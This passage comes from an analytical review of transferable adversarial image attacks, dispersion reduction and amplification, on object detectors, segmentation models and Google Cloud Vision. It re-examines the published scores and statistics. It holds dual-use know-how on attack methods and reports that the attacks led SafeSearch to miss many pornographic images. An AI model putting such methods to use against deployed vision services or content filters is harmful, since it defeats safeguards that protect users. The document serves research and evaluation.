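$$l(x)=2\,\mathrm{std}\big(f_i(x_0)\big)-\mathrm{std}\big(f_i(x)\big)$$

This loss reaches zero when the standard deviation is twice its original value. The general formula has an adjustable multiplier, which they set to 2 because that value performed best on a small subset of the data. In the formula as printed, the multiplier should make no difference, because it appears only in the first term, which is constant and drops out of the gradient. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps raising the standard deviation even after it has doubled. If the choice did affect their results, their code must have used the multiplier in some other way,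 for example to stop the attack once it reached the target.

With signed steps of equal size, the first step of DA would raise every pixel value that the first step of dispersion reduction lowers, and vice versa. By the linear argument of Lu and colleagues, DA should therefore raise the correct class's score. Doubling the deviations in (4, 1, 0, 3) gives (6, 0, −2, 4), which raises the score of class 1 from 7 to 10, its lead over rival A from 6 to 12, and its lead over rival B from 4 to 11. This agrees with the photographic analogy, since a moderate increase in contrast usually makes objects easier to see.

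Haleta and colleagues first ran DA between four classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-101, Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2), using each in turn as the surrogate. They found that 100 iterations gave a decent success rate and that more than 500 were not worth the time. Inception-v3 resisted the attack best. They suggest this is because its modules combine features of several sizes within one layer.

For the test across tasks, they attacked a layer about 45% of the way through an ImageNet classifier for 200 iterations, with the same budget of 16 as Lu and colleagues. The targets included the detectors Fast R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and YOLOv3 and the segmentation model DeepLabv3, and they scored both detection and segmentation by mAP on COCO validation images. They compared DA with dispersion reduction and three attacks that use a task-specific loss: FGSM, which takes a single large gradient step; BIM, its repeated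 version; and L-BFGS, an older search method.

Both dispersion attacks did more damage than the three loss-based ones. DA also beat dispersion reduction in most setups. The difference was sometimes marginal and sometimes what Haleta and colleagues call "pretty significant", as with DeepLabv3. Their conclusion that DA outperforms all the other attacks is broader than these results support.

The ranking of the two dispersion attacks is less certain than the finding that both work. Haleta and colleagues chose the layer depth from tests of DA and tuned its multiplier, so the settings may have favoured it. The other attacks in their comparison were also weaker than those in the CVPR paper, because they left out momentum, random resizing and gradient blurring. In their printed formula for BIM, each step is as large as the whole perturbation budget, which would leave that attack little chance to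 refine an image. These problems don't undermine the most important result for the contrast explanation, which is that an attack that raised the spread also misled detectors and segmentation models.

### Why amplification might work better

Haleta and colleagues attribute DA's advantage to how channels relate to each other. Many channels in a trained network are near duplicates, while others are negatively correlated, meaning one tends to be high where the other is low. They show an example from a layer about 40% of the way through MobileNetV2. They consider it hard for dispersion reduction to bring opposing channels together, as it must. DA can push these channels further apart without changing how they relate, so they expect it to distort the activations more within the same perturbation budget.

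A small example casts doubt on the first half of this explanation. If one channel has the values (4, 0) and another has (0, 4), their correlation is −1. Halving the spread gives (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the correlation is still −1. Dispersion reduction can therefore flatten the map considerably without reversing any relationship between channels, which become alike only when the map is completely flat.

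The difference in how far each attack can go offers a simpler reason. Dispersion reduction has a natural end point at a standard deviation of zero, and DA has none. The distance the feature map must travel, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, has a lower limit that depends on the change in standard deviation:

$$\lVert a'-a\rVert\;\ge\;\sqrt{n-1}\;\big|\mathrm{Std}(a')-\mathrm{Std}(a)\big|$$

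Halving the standard deviation of (4, 1, 0, 3) requires a distance of at least 1.58. Doubling it requires at least 3.16, the same as flattening the map completely. If DA came close to its target of doubling the spread, it disturbed the feature map at least as much as complete flattening requires. Haleta and colleagues do not report the spread that either attack achieved, so we can't tell whether this happened.

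Dispersion reduction also leaves larger patches of dull grey in the images than DA does, and these sometimes resemble the artefacts of a low-resolution camera. DA produces brighter colours and patterns like those of DeepDream, which changes an image to maximize the activation of chosen neurons and so reveals the patterns they detect. According to Haleta and colleagues, the results are alike because raising a layer's spread also tends to push at least some of its neurons towards very high values.

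They also compared the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures similarity to the original and is higher when the average squared change is smaller. Dispersion reduction had the best PSNR in all their experiments, with DA slightly behind. A large difference is unlikely here because both attacks tend to use most of their budget, and changing every pixel value by the full 16 would give a PSNR of about 24 decibels.

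### Loss of contrast or any large disturbance

The success of DA shows that an attack can mislead other models without lowering the contrast of a feature map. Haleta and colleagues propose a broader explanation, in which the attack gives the later layers values unlike any they received in training, making their outputs unpredictable. Flattening would then be just one way to produce such values.

Several other attacks support the broader account. Haleta and colleagues also tried reducing the distance between two images in feature space. They report that manipulations other than flattening were effective, and that DA transferred best. The earlier attack by Naseer and colleagues pushed the feature map away from the original in whatever direction was easiest, and it lowered the scores of both a detector and a segmentation model.

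Another attack that doesn't use flattening, by Mopuri and colleagues, drives a network's activations as high as possible. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how they search for a single perturbation, for use on any image, that does this when the network receives the perturbation alone. The search needs no training images, and raising the activations of only some layers worked about as well as raising all of them. Both that review and *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) note that the method can also attack segmentation and depth-estimation models. These results show that the objective suits several tasks, but they are weaker evidence about transfer, because neither review states that the perturbations for segmentation and depth came from a classifier.

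But something besides the size of the disturbance must also matter. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on models in which several heads share one backbone. The attacker has full access to the backbone but knows nothing about one hidden task, such as estimating a visitor's age in a system whose only disclosed task is identifying people. The attacker retrains a copy of the model on the visible tasks alone, which makes the copy forget the hidden one, and then alters an image so that the original backbone's features resemble the copy's.

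On face and clothing datasets, this reduced performance on the hidden task by at least 20% compared with existing attacks that require no access to the target, with only a limited effect on the visible tasks. All the heads received the same altered features, so the direction of the change determined which heads failed. However, the attacker had access to the target's own backbone, which makes such precise control much easier than in a transfer attack.

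Dispersion reduction may therefore work partly by removing contrast after all, which fits the grey patches and vanishing objects, while DA works by adding strong false patterns, which fits the DeepDream-like textures. A budget of 16 can erase a faint texture completely. If pixel values alternate between 110 and 130, moving each by 10 makes them all 120. An edge between 50 and 200 would keep most of its contrast, because the same budget can only narrow the gap from 150 to 118. Any target model that relies on the faint texture would lose it, whatever its architecture.

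A direct test would make both attacks move the feature map by the same distance, then count missed objects and false detections separately. If lost contrast itself matters, flattening should cause more missed objects than an equally large change in another direction. It would also help to measure the target models' feature maps, because Lu and colleagues measured the drop in spread in VGG-16, the surrogate, and a target with different filters may respond differently to the same pixels.

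Both explanations depend on the target reacting to the same patterns as the surrogate, and Haleta and colleagues point to cases where it does not. Barni and colleagues, whom they cite, studied classifiers that detect manipulated photographs and found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks with different architectures or training data, and worst when both differed. Haleta and colleagues attribute this to shallow networks trained from scratch, whose features are specific to their task and data. They therefore limit their claims to models with a general-purpose backbone pretrained on a large collection such as ImageNet.

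## Measured effect on object detectors and segmentation models

In the CVPR paper's main experiment, Lu and colleagues used three public classifiers to make altered images, then tested them on five object detectors and two segmentation models. Dispersion reduction lowered most scores further than four label-based attacks did. But its average lead is about half what the paper reports, because the published averages include runs in which the other attacks used weaker settings.

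### Models, images and settings

The surrogates were VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. The detectors were YOLOv3 with a DarkNet-53 backbone, SSD (a fast detector) with a small MobileNet backbone, and RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 backbones. Mask R-CNN also outlines each object it finds. The segmentation models were DeepLabv3 and FCN, both with a ResNet-101 backbone. The paper also lists a third segmentation model, DeepLabv3+, but gives no results for it.

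Lu and colleagues used 1,000 validation images each from COCO and VOC, and 5,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet's validation set. All seven target models were trained on COCO, which has 80 object classes, so for VOC images they counted only the 20 classes the two datasets share. They scored results on COCO and VOC against human labels and used relative scores for ImageNet.

Every attack had a perturbation budget of 16. Dispersion reduction ran for 100 steps of size 4. The comparison attacks (PGD, MI-FGSM, DIM and TI-DIM) ran twice, once at their default settings of 20 steps of size 1 (1.6 for TI-DIM) and once at the same settings as dispersion reduction. The second runs give the fairer comparison, because 20 steps of size 1 can leave part of the budget unused.

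The comparison attacks need ImageNet labels, which COCO and VOC images don't have, and the paper doesn't explain what replaced them. The obvious choice is the surrogate's prediction, but a street scene with many objects has no single correct label.

### Scores with VGG-16 as the surrogate

The table gives the scores with VGG-16 as the surrogate, which gave dispersion reduction its best average results. Each cell shows the COCO score, then the VOC score. Every attack ran for 100 steps of size 4, except in the first column of scores.

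| Target model | TI-DIM, default settings | PGD | MI-FGSM | DIM | TI-DIM | Dispersion reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, mAP | 25.8 / 41.4 | 21.6 / 38.7 | 19.0 / 35.0 | 20.0 / 37.6 | 19.5 / 33.4 | 19.8 / 38.2 |
| RetinaNet, mAP | 9.6 / 17.4 | 7.2 / 14.6 | 5.8 / 10.6 | 6.2 / 13.0 | 7.7 / 13.1 | 5.3 / 8.7 |
| SSD, mAP | 10.4 / 19.9 | 7.9 / 18.2 | 7.0 / 19.1 | 6.5 / 14.9 | 7.5 / 16.7 | 3.9 / 8.2 |
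| Faster R-CNN, mAP | 6.5 / 7.5 | 4.9 / 6.4 | 4.4 / 5.0 | 4.1 / 5.0 | 4.0 / 5.2 | 2.5 / 2.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, mAP | 7.4 / 9.2 | 5.7 / 9.7 | 4.8 / 7.1 | 4.6 / 6.7 | 4.8 / 6.6 | 3.2 / 5.1 |
| DeepLabv3, mIoU | 29.9 / 31.1 | 22.3 / 24.0 | 19.9 / 21.6 | 21.2 / 23.7 | 23.8 / 24.7 | 17.2 / 21.8 |
| FCN, mIoU | 21.9 / 23.0 | 17.1 / 18.1 | 22.0 / 16.5 | 16.2 / 16.9 | 18.9 / 19.2 | 12.9 / 14.4 |

Dispersion reduction had its clearest win against SSD, where it lowered mAP on VOC to 8.2, compared with 14.9 for the next best attack. Against Faster R-CNN, it lowered mAP on VOC to 2.8, also roughly half the next best attack's 5.0, but this difference matters less in practice because a detector with an mAP of 5 is already close to useless.

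Across all three surrogates, dispersion reduction produced the lowest score in 25 of the 30 detection comparisons on COCO and VOC. For segmentation, Lu and colleagues report 11 wins out of 12, but their table shows 10. They appear to have miscounted the result for DeepLabv3 on VOC, where MI-FGSM lowered the score to 21.6 and dispersion reduction only to 21.8 (see the table above). On ImageNet, dispersion reduction won 17 of 21 comparisons.

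These comparisons are not independent, because Mask R-CNN is largely Faster R-CNN with an extra branch for object outlines. Here the two also share a backbone design, and their scores move together. The paper gives one number per comparison, with no estimate of how much the score would vary with another sample of 1,000 images. Some of the wins are narrow, such as 14.3 against 14.6 for Faster R-CNN on VOC with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

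### The averages at matched settings

The paper's main results are averages over all three surrogates and both labelled datasets. Dispersion reduction lowered detection performance to 12.8 mAP, compared with 16.7 for TI-DIM, the best of the comparison attacks. It lowered segmentation performance to 20.0 mIoU, compared with 25.9 for DIM.

The individual scores in the paper's tables show how these averages came about. TI-DIM's 30 detection scores at the default settings average 18.7, and its 30 scores at the matched settings average 14.7. The published 16.7 is the mean of all 60. Dispersion reduction has only its 30 scores at the stronger settings, so the published comparison sets its only configuration against a mixture of strong and weak runs. Recomputing the other averages in the same way gives:

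| Attack | Detection, default | Detection, matched | Detection, published | Segmentation, default | Segmentation, matched | Segmentation, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.5 | 20.7 | 26.1 | 39.9 | 27.2 | 33.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 27.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 | 35.0 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| DIM | 20.6 | 16.6 | 18.6 | 28.6 | 23.3 | 25.9 |
| TI-DIM | 18.7 | 14.7 | 16.7 | 28.9 | 23.9 | 26.4 |
| Dispersion reduction | – | 12.8 | 12.8 | – | 20.0 | 20.0 |

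At matched settings, dispersion reduction's lead falls to 1.9 points in detection and 3.3 in segmentation. Changing the settings alone lowered TI-DIM's detection average by 4.0 points and PGD's by 10.8, a larger effect than switching from TI-DIM to dispersion reduction.

The published ImageNet averages also overstate dispersion reduction's lead. For detection, the published relative scores are 7.4 for dispersion reduction and 11.2 for TI-DIM, but DIM and TI-DIM both average 9.5 at matched settings. For segmentation, the published scores are 16.9 and 21.7, but DIM and TI-DIM both average 19.3 at matched settings. Dispersion reduction still leads on ImageNet, where the comparison attacks have correct labels to use, so its lead doesn't depend on the missing labels in COCO and VOC.

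At least one entry in the tables looks like a misprint. DIM's score for Mask R-CNN on VOC, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, rises from 27.7 at the default settings to 44.6 at the stronger ones, while every other detection score for DIM falls. If the true figure is 24.6, DIM's matched average drops from 16.6 to 15.9, which still leaves it behind TI-DIM. Two of MI-FGSM's segmentation scores for FCN also look too high, but MI-FGSM was not close to the best comparison attack on that task.

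The paper's introduction claims that dispersion reduction gives 52% lower mAP and 31% lower mIoU than the best comparison attack, but the published averages don't support either number. They show a 23% reduction in both, from 16.7 to 12.8 for mAP and from 25.9 to 20.0 for mIoU. At matched settings, the reductions are 13% for mAP and 14% for mIoU.

Dividing the gap by dispersion reduction's own average doesn't reproduce the printed 52% for detection and 31% for segmentation either. It gives 31% for detection and 29% for segmentation on COCO and VOC, and 51% and 28% on ImageNet. The 52% may come from the ImageNet detection scores, but then the 31% would also be a detection figure, not a segmentation one.

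### Twenty steps against five hundred

Lu and colleagues also ran every attack on COCO for 20, 100 and 500 steps. They report that dispersion reduction does more damage in 20 steps than the comparison attacks do in 500. They tested this on RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and two versions of SSD, one of which appears nowhere else in their results. They did not include YOLOv3, on which dispersion reduction does worst relative to the other attacks.

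The supplement allows a partial check, because its experiment on partial feature maps includes standard dispersion reduction at 20 steps of size 1. Those runs cover six of the seven target models (all except SSD), giving 18 comparisons on COCO. Dispersion reduction at 20 steps did better than the best competing attack at 100 steps in 10 of them, tied in one and did worse in seven.

Four of those seven losses were on YOLOv3 or DeepLabv3. Three of the four had VGG-16 or ResNet-152 as the surrogate and ranged from 0.8 to 2.2 points, and the other was 0.9 points. The remaining three losses were on the detectors with ResNet-50 backbones. For example, RetinaNet scored 5.9 after 20 steps of dispersion reduction on VGG-16 and 5.8 after 100 steps of MI-FGSM. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Faster R-CNN scored 10.5 after dispersion reduction and 9.9 after 100 steps of TI-DIM.

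The supplement's runs show that the paper's claim doesn't hold for every target and surrogate. They don't flatly contradict it, because the paper doesn't give the step size behind its 20-step results. Lu and colleagues found no sign that longer runs made any of the attacks transfer worse, so the attacks should transfer at least as well after 500 steps as after 100.

The averages for those six models on COCO show a more modest advantage:

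| Attack | Detection, 20 steps | Detection, 100 steps | Segmentation, 20 steps | Segmentation, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 15.2 | 12.1 | 26.7 | 22.3 |
| TI-DIM | 14.6 | 11.4 | 28.2 | 23.5 |
| Dispersion reduction | 10.9 | 9.7 | 20.8 | 18.2 |

With 20 steps, dispersion reduction did slightly more damage on average than TI-DIM or DIM did with 100. Increasing the steps to 100 helped it little but helped the other two a lot, so its lead over TI-DIM in detection shrank from 3.7 points to 1.7. An attacker with many images and little computing time would therefore benefit most from it. Each step takes less computation than a step of a label-based attack because it stops at a middle layer.

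### Why YOLOv3 is the exception

Dispersion reduction lost five detection comparisons on COCO and VOC, all on YOLOv3. It won the sixth YOLOv3 comparison, which was on COCO with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Averaged over these six comparisons, YOLOv3 scored 32.3 after dispersion reduction and 30.2 after TI-DIM at matched settings. On the other four detectors, the averages were 7.9 and 10.8, respectively. Dispersion reduction's overall lead of 1.9 points therefore combines a lead of about 3 points on those four detectors with a deficit of about 2 on YOLOv3.

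Where dispersion reduction lost to another attack, it lost by more on VOC than on COCO. On COCO, the best competing attack was ahead by 0.8 points with VGG-16 and 0.4 with ResNet-152, and these gaps could easily be chance. On VOC, TI-DIM was ahead by 4.8 points with VGG-16, 2.9 with Inception-v3 and 7.1 with ResNet-152.

These losses also depend on the number of steps. At 20 steps on COCO, dispersion reduction beat every comparison attack on YOLOv3 with all three surrogates. With VGG-16, for instance, it reduced the detector's score to 21.2, compared with 25.8 for TI-DIM. The other attacks caught up or overtook it only in the longer runs. A researcher who used only the default settings for the comparison attacks would have concluded that dispersion reduction wins on all five detectors.

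Other transferred attacks also work poorly on YOLOv3. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) tested EBAD, an attack computed on surrogate detectors, on 500 COCO images with a budget of 10. Images made on other detectors lowered YOLOv3's mAP by an average of 5.1%, compared with 10.0% for Faster R-CNN and 11.1% for RetinaNet. Images made on YOLOv3 itself lowered its mAP by 22.8%, while images made on Faster R-CNN lowered that detector's mAP by 17.4%. YOLOv3 therefore isn't especially robust, but its weaknesses seem to differ from those of the other detectors, which makes them hard to find on a surrogate.

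YOLOv3 may be the exception because it was the only target with a DarkNet-53 backbone. But that can't be the whole explanation, because SSD was the only target with a MobileNet backbone, and dispersion reduction had its clearest win there. Lu and colleagues don't discuss the exception.

### Choice of surrogate and shared backbones

The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice between the leading attacks. Dispersion reduction left an average mAP of 9.8 with VGG-16 as the surrogate, 11.1 with ResNet-152 and 17.5 with Inception-v3. Plain PGD, the oldest of the attacks, left 13.5 with VGG-16 at the matched settings, so it was more effective than dispersion reduction with Inception-v3.

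Image size may account for part of this difference. The paper lists sizes of 224 by 224 pixels for VGG-16 and ResNet-152 and 299 by 299 for Inception-v3. If the target models received the altered images at those sizes, the images in the Inception-v3 tests had more detail, which would raise the targets' scores regardless of the attack.

Five of the seven targets use a ResNet backbone with 50 or 101 layers. One of the surrogates is also a ResNet, but it has 152 layers, so no target shares its exact backbone with a surrogate. On average, dispersion reduction worked better against these five targets with VGG-16 as the surrogate than with ResNet-152. It reduced the three ResNet-50 detectors to an average of 4.6 mAP with VGG-16 and 5.3 with ResNet-152, and the two segmentation models to averages of 16.6 and 20.9 mIoU. Similarity within the ResNet family therefore doesn't explain the attack's success,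 and the attack carried over between different families of backbone, at least from VGG-16.

Research on other attacks gives mixed evidence about how much a shared backbone helps:

- *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that images made on detectors and segmentation models with a ResNet-50 backbone also misled models with ResNet-101, and vice versa, regardless of the task. The strength of the effect varied considerably between targets.
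- In the EBAD tests, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* found that a shared ResNet-50 backbone generally increased the damage, but not consistently. RetinaNet lost up to 19% of its mAP to surrogates with that backbone, while two other detectors that also used it never lost more than 10%.
- *Demiguise Attack* (2021) is closest to the setting here, because it made images on classifiers and tested them on detectors. Of its four classifiers, ResNet-50 produced the fewest images that misled a Faster R-CNN with the same backbone when the researchers used one of their two versions of the attack.

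For segmentation, the CVPR experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the backbone, because both models have the same backbone. Testing a segmentation model with a VGG or MobileNet backbone would have helped.

### A smaller budget and a combined surrogate

A change of 16 in a pixel value is often visible in smooth areas such as sky. Lu and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with a maximum change of 8, which they describe as imperceptible unless the viewer can compare the image with the original. They tested only YOLOv3 and DeepLabv3 on COCO, and ran every attack for 20 steps of size 1.

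| Surrogate | YOLOv3, budget 16 | YOLOv3, budget 8 | DeepLabv3, budget 16 | DeepLabv3, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 21.2 | 31.5 | 20.8 | 34.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 24.8 | 41.1 | 25.8 | 42.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 24.3 | 33.6 | 26.7 | 36.5 |

The table shows the scores after dispersion reduction at 20 steps. With the smaller perturbation budget, YOLOv3 scored between 31 and 41 mAP, roughly 9 to 16 points higher than with the larger one. DeepLabv3's scores were higher by a similar amount. The attack's strongest results therefore depend on the larger budget, at which a careful viewer might notice the change to the image.

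Dispersion reduction still did more damage than the comparison attacks in five of the six tests. With VGG-16, for example, the best of the others left YOLOv3 at 34.7 and DeepLabv3 at 38.7. The exception was again YOLOv3 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, where PGD left the score at 40.1 and dispersion reduction left it at 41.1. PGD's score there may be an error, because it beats the three more elaborate attacks by 2.8 to 5.1 points, which it doesn't do anywhere else in these results. The supplement doesn't include a budget of 8 at 100 steps. With the larger budget, the other attacks closed much of the gap at that number of steps.

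Lu and colleagues also computed the alteration on all three surrogates at once. Compared with using VGG-16 alone, this lowered YOLOv3's score on COCO from 19.8 to 19.2 and FCN's from 12.9 to 12.7, but raised Faster R-CNN's from 2.46 to 2.53. The combination gave the lowest score on three of the six targets, and a single surrogate did slightly better on the other three. The researchers don't recommend the combination because it takes much more computing time for almost no benefit.

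This is surprising, because attacking several models at once usually improves transfer. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection*, EBAD did more damage to every unseen detector with four varied surrogate detectors than with two. The way the researchers combined the three classifiers might explain the result, but the supplement doesn't specify it. If they added the three standard deviations, the network whose standard deviation is most sensitive to the pixels would dominate the gradient, and the other two would have little influence. The scores are close to those of VGG-16 alone, as they would be if VGG-16 dominated.

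Even so, the combination could be useful to an attacker who doesn't know which surrogate is best. For example, choosing Inception-v3 alone would have left YOLOv3 at 24.2 mAP, compared with 19.2 for the combination.

### Missing clean scores

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the target models' scores on the unaltered COCO and VOC images, so we can compare the attacks with each other but can't calculate how much each one lowered a model's score.

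Published scores for similar models are only a rough guide. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* lists 58.1 mAP for Faster R-CNN and 52.8 for YOLOv3 on the full COCO validation set, but for different trained versions. Lu and colleagues don't state how much a predicted box had to overlap a human-drawn one in their COCO and VOC tests, and requiring more overlap lowers the scores.

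Image size could matter even more. COCO photographs are often about 640 by 480 pixels. Shrinking one to 224 by 224 removes more than 80% of its pixels, and an object 32 pixels wide becomes about 11 pixels wide. A detector would miss many small objects in the shrunken image even without an attack. If the researchers scored the targets on shrunken images, some of the apparent damage from the attack is due to resizing. This would affect all the attacks alike, so it doesn't change their ranking.

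The detectors' scores on unaltered images are missing, but their scores under the weakest attack in the paper give a rough lower limit, because an attack is unlikely to improve a detector much. After PGD at its default settings on Inception-v3, YOLOv3 scored 67.5 on VOC, RetinaNet 51.8 and Faster R-CNN 45.7. With dispersion reduction on the same surrogate and at the same image size, the scores were 45.1, 18.9 and 14.3 respectively. Inception-v3 was the surrogate from which dispersion reduction worked worst, yet it still removed at least about a third of YOLOv3's score and about two thirds of the other two.

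The ImageNet results avoid the problem because an unaltered image scores 100 by definition. Dispersion reduction left an average relative mAP of 7.4 and a relative mIoU of 16.9, so the targets' output bore little resemblance to their output on the unaltered images. *Cross-Task Attack* (2024), which does compare its results with clean scores, reports a much smaller effect. In its own tests of dispersion reduction on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models trained on VOC, the average drop in mAP was 20.6%.

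Differences in settings can produce gaps of this size. In the layer test by Jia and colleagues, which used Adam, the attack on conv3-3 reduced RetinaNet to 18.3 mAP and YOLOv3 to 33.8 on ImageNet images. The relative scores in the CVPR supplement are 3.6 and 17.0. The two tests may have used different reference labels, so the optimizer may explain only part of the difference.

### No comparison with random noise

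The experiment also lacks a random-noise control. Changing every pixel value by up to 16 degrades an image even when the changes are random. Adding random changes of the same size to the same images and scoring the target models again would show how much of the damage comes from flattening the feature map.

This control is especially important for the relative scores, where losing even a wrong box counts as damage. Harmless noise could therefore noticeably lower a relative score while barely changing the score against human labels.

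*Attack Anything* (2024), a study of attacks that alter the background of a scene, suggests that noise would explain only a small part of the damage. It reports scores for 19 detectors on clean images and on images with random noise. The average fell from 39.8 to 36.7, the largest drop was 5.5 points, and one detector improved. The noise and the images differ from those in the CVPR experiment, so these figures are only a rough guide to what to expect there. The EBAD tests did include a random-noise baseline, with changes of up to 10.

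PGD is a partial substitute for the missing control because it changes the image under the same limit but with a different aim. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and matched settings, Faster R-CNN scored 31.7 on VOC under PGD and 14.3 under dispersion reduction. So the aim of the changes matters, unless dispersion reduction also makes larger changes on average. The papers don't rule this out, because they report the maximum change per pixel value but not the average, and two attacks with the same maximum can have very different averages. In the EBAD tests, which had a limit of 10, the average change was close to 10 in the first few steps and later fell to about 5.

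A fair control would therefore match the perturbation's average change as well as its maximum. Noise with the same coarse, blotchy texture would also be a useful control, since fine grain may disrupt a detector less than larger patches do. Other researchers could run these controls and measure the missing clean scores on the test images that Lu and colleagues released.

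## Measured effect on Google Cloud Vision, including text recognition

The targets so far were public models with known backbones, but outsiders don't know Google Cloud Vision's architecture or training data. Jia and colleagues tested dispersion reduction on four of the service's functions, and the attack lowered nine of ten scores more than either of two comparison attacks did. However, the experiment was small, and Google has since released new models for all four functions.

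### Four functions and their scores

The researchers drew 100 random images from each of three collections: ImageNet's validation set, a set of pornographic images from a public tool called NSFW Data Scraper, and COCO-Text, which consists of photographs containing text. Lu and colleagues explain that Google's query fees ruled out a larger test. The four functions and their scores were:

- **Labels** names the contents of an image. The score is the share of ImageNet pictures that kept the same top label after the attack.
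- **Objects** draws boxes around objects and names them. The score is mAP on ImageNet pictures, with a required overlap of at least half.
- **SafeSearch** rates how likely an image is to contain explicit material. The score is the share of the pornographic images that Google still rated "likely" or "very likely" to be adult content.
- **Texts** finds and reads text. It has two scores, one for each step.

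For labels and objects, the correct answer is Google's own output on the unaltered image, so both scores start at 100. The papers give the same starting point for SafeSearch, but its score counts flagged images, so it starts at 100% only if Google flagged every image before the attack. Both papers also list "baseline" figures, such as 82.5% for labels, which are the best published results on each task, not Google's scores on the unaltered images.

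The surrogates were VGG-16 and ResNet-152, attacked at the same middle layers as in the tests on public models. Every attack had a perturbation budget of 16. Dispersion reduction used the Adam optimizer, while MI-FGSM and DIM ran for 20 steps at their default settings. The test did not include PGD or TI-DIM.

| Score | VGG-16, dispersion reduction | VGG-16, DIM | VGG-16, MI-FGSM | ResNet-152, dispersion reduction | ResNet-152, DIM | ResNet-152, MI-FGSM |
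|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, accuracy | 23% | 39% | 41% | 25% | 49% | 37% |
| Objects, mAP | 32.9 | 36.5 | 42.6 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 41.0 |
| SafeSearch, accuracy | 35% | 57% | 62% | 31% | 60% | 61% |
| Finding text, AP | 20.9 | 29.9 | 38.2 | 34.6 | 34.2 | 40.4 |
| Words read correctly | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 9.5% | 15.1% | 17.4% |

Dispersion reduction had its largest lead on SafeSearch. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Google still flagged 31 of the 100 pornographic images after dispersion reduction, compared with 60 after DIM. An image counts as a miss if Google rates it anywhere below "likely", whether "possible" or "very unlikely".

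Dispersion reduction lost only one comparison, text detection on images made using ResNet-152, where DIM lowered the score to 34.2 and dispersion reduction lowered it to 34.6. Jia and colleagues report that dispersion reduction beat the other attacks by 11% on average. Its margin over the better of the two comparison attacks averages 11.6 points across the ten comparisons, which roughly agrees, although this average mixes percentages of images, percentages of words and two kinds of detection score.

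The choice of surrogate hardly affected dispersion reduction on labels, objects and explicit content, where scores differed by at most four points. It mattered more for text, where images made with VGG-16 reduced the detection score to 20.9 and those made with ResNet-152 reduced it only to 34.6. Google also read more than twice as many words correctly in the ResNet-152 images.

Google's object detector resisted the attack about as well as YOLOv3, the most resistant of the open detectors. In the preprint's layer test, YOLOv3 scored 33.8 after the attack on the same VGG-16 layer.

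### Finding text and reading it

A text recognition system finds the text in an image and then turns each piece into a string of characters. Either step can fail, so Jia and colleagues used two scores, following the rules of a 2017 text-reading competition on COCO-Text.

The score for finding text is average precision (AP), computed as for an object detector with "text" as its only class. This score doesn't depend on what the service reads inside a box. The score for reading is the percentage of words in which the service gets every character right, ignoring case.

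One of the papers' sample images shows the difference between finding text and reading it. Google returned "STOP", "HAWMER" and "TIME" for the unaltered picture, and "STO)", "HAWWER" and "TWC" for the altered one. It still found three pieces of text, so the detection score could have stayed high, but it read all three differently. "STO)" counts as a complete failure even though a person would probably guess the word.

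An attack can leave text findable and still make it unreadable, so the scores for finding and reading text can diverge. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, DIM and dispersion reduction were almost equal at hiding text from the service (34.2 and 34.6), but Google read 15.1% of the words correctly after DIM and 9.5% after dispersion reduction. With VGG-16, the text was easier to find after MI-FGSM than after DIM (38.2 and 29.9), but the reading scores were nearly the same.

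The same sample also shows a weakness of relative scores. The sign presumably said "hammer". If the researchers scored words against Google's misreading of the original image, an altered image that Google read as "HAMMER" would count as a successful attack.

It's unclear whether the papers scored words this way. COCO-Text comes with human transcriptions, and the papers' note about using Google's output mentions accuracy, mAP and AP but not the word score. If they used the transcriptions, Google's starting score was probably below 100%, and the attack caused a smaller drop than 4.1% suggests. The comparison between attacks would still be fair, because all three started from the same score.

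The papers also don't specify how the researchers ranked the boxes to calculate average precision (AP), or which text-detection feature they used. AP requires ranking boxes by confidence, but according to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, users couldn't request confidence scores from the ordinary text-detection feature until December 2020. A separate feature for dense documents had offered them since 2018.

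### What 100 images can show

A score based on 100 images is imprecise. For a true rate near 23%, the standard error is about 4 points, so the label accuracy after dispersion reduction with VGG-16 could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31%. DIM left 39%, a gap of 16 points. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.23\times 0.77}{100}+\frac{0.39\times 0.61}{100}}\approx 0.064$$

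or 6.4 points. The gap is then about 2.5 standard errors, which would be unlikely if the two attacks were equally strong.

The samples are probably not independent, because the researchers presumably used the same 100 pictures for both attacks. The gap in standard errors then depends on how often the two attacks had different results on the same picture. It would be 4.4 standard errors if every picture that kept its label after dispersion reduction also kept it after DIM, and 2.1 if no picture kept its label after both attacks. The papers don't give results for individual images, but some pictures are usually harder to disrupt than others whatever the attack, so the true figure is more likely to be above 2.5 than below it.

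By the same calculation for independent samples, the SafeSearch gaps have the strongest statistical support, at 3.2 standard errors with VGG-16 and 4.3 with ResNet-152. The label gap with ResNet-152, 25% against 37% for MI-FGSM, is only 1.9 standard errors.

Such a simple estimate isn't possible for the object scores. The 100 pictures are spread over many kinds of object, so most classes will have only a few examples, and one missed box can change a class's average precision a great deal. The 3.6-point lead over DIM with VGG-16 could easily be chance. For the word score, the papers don't give the number of words. Words in the same photograph also tend to succeed or fail together, so even several hundred words would carry less information than the same number of separate photographs.

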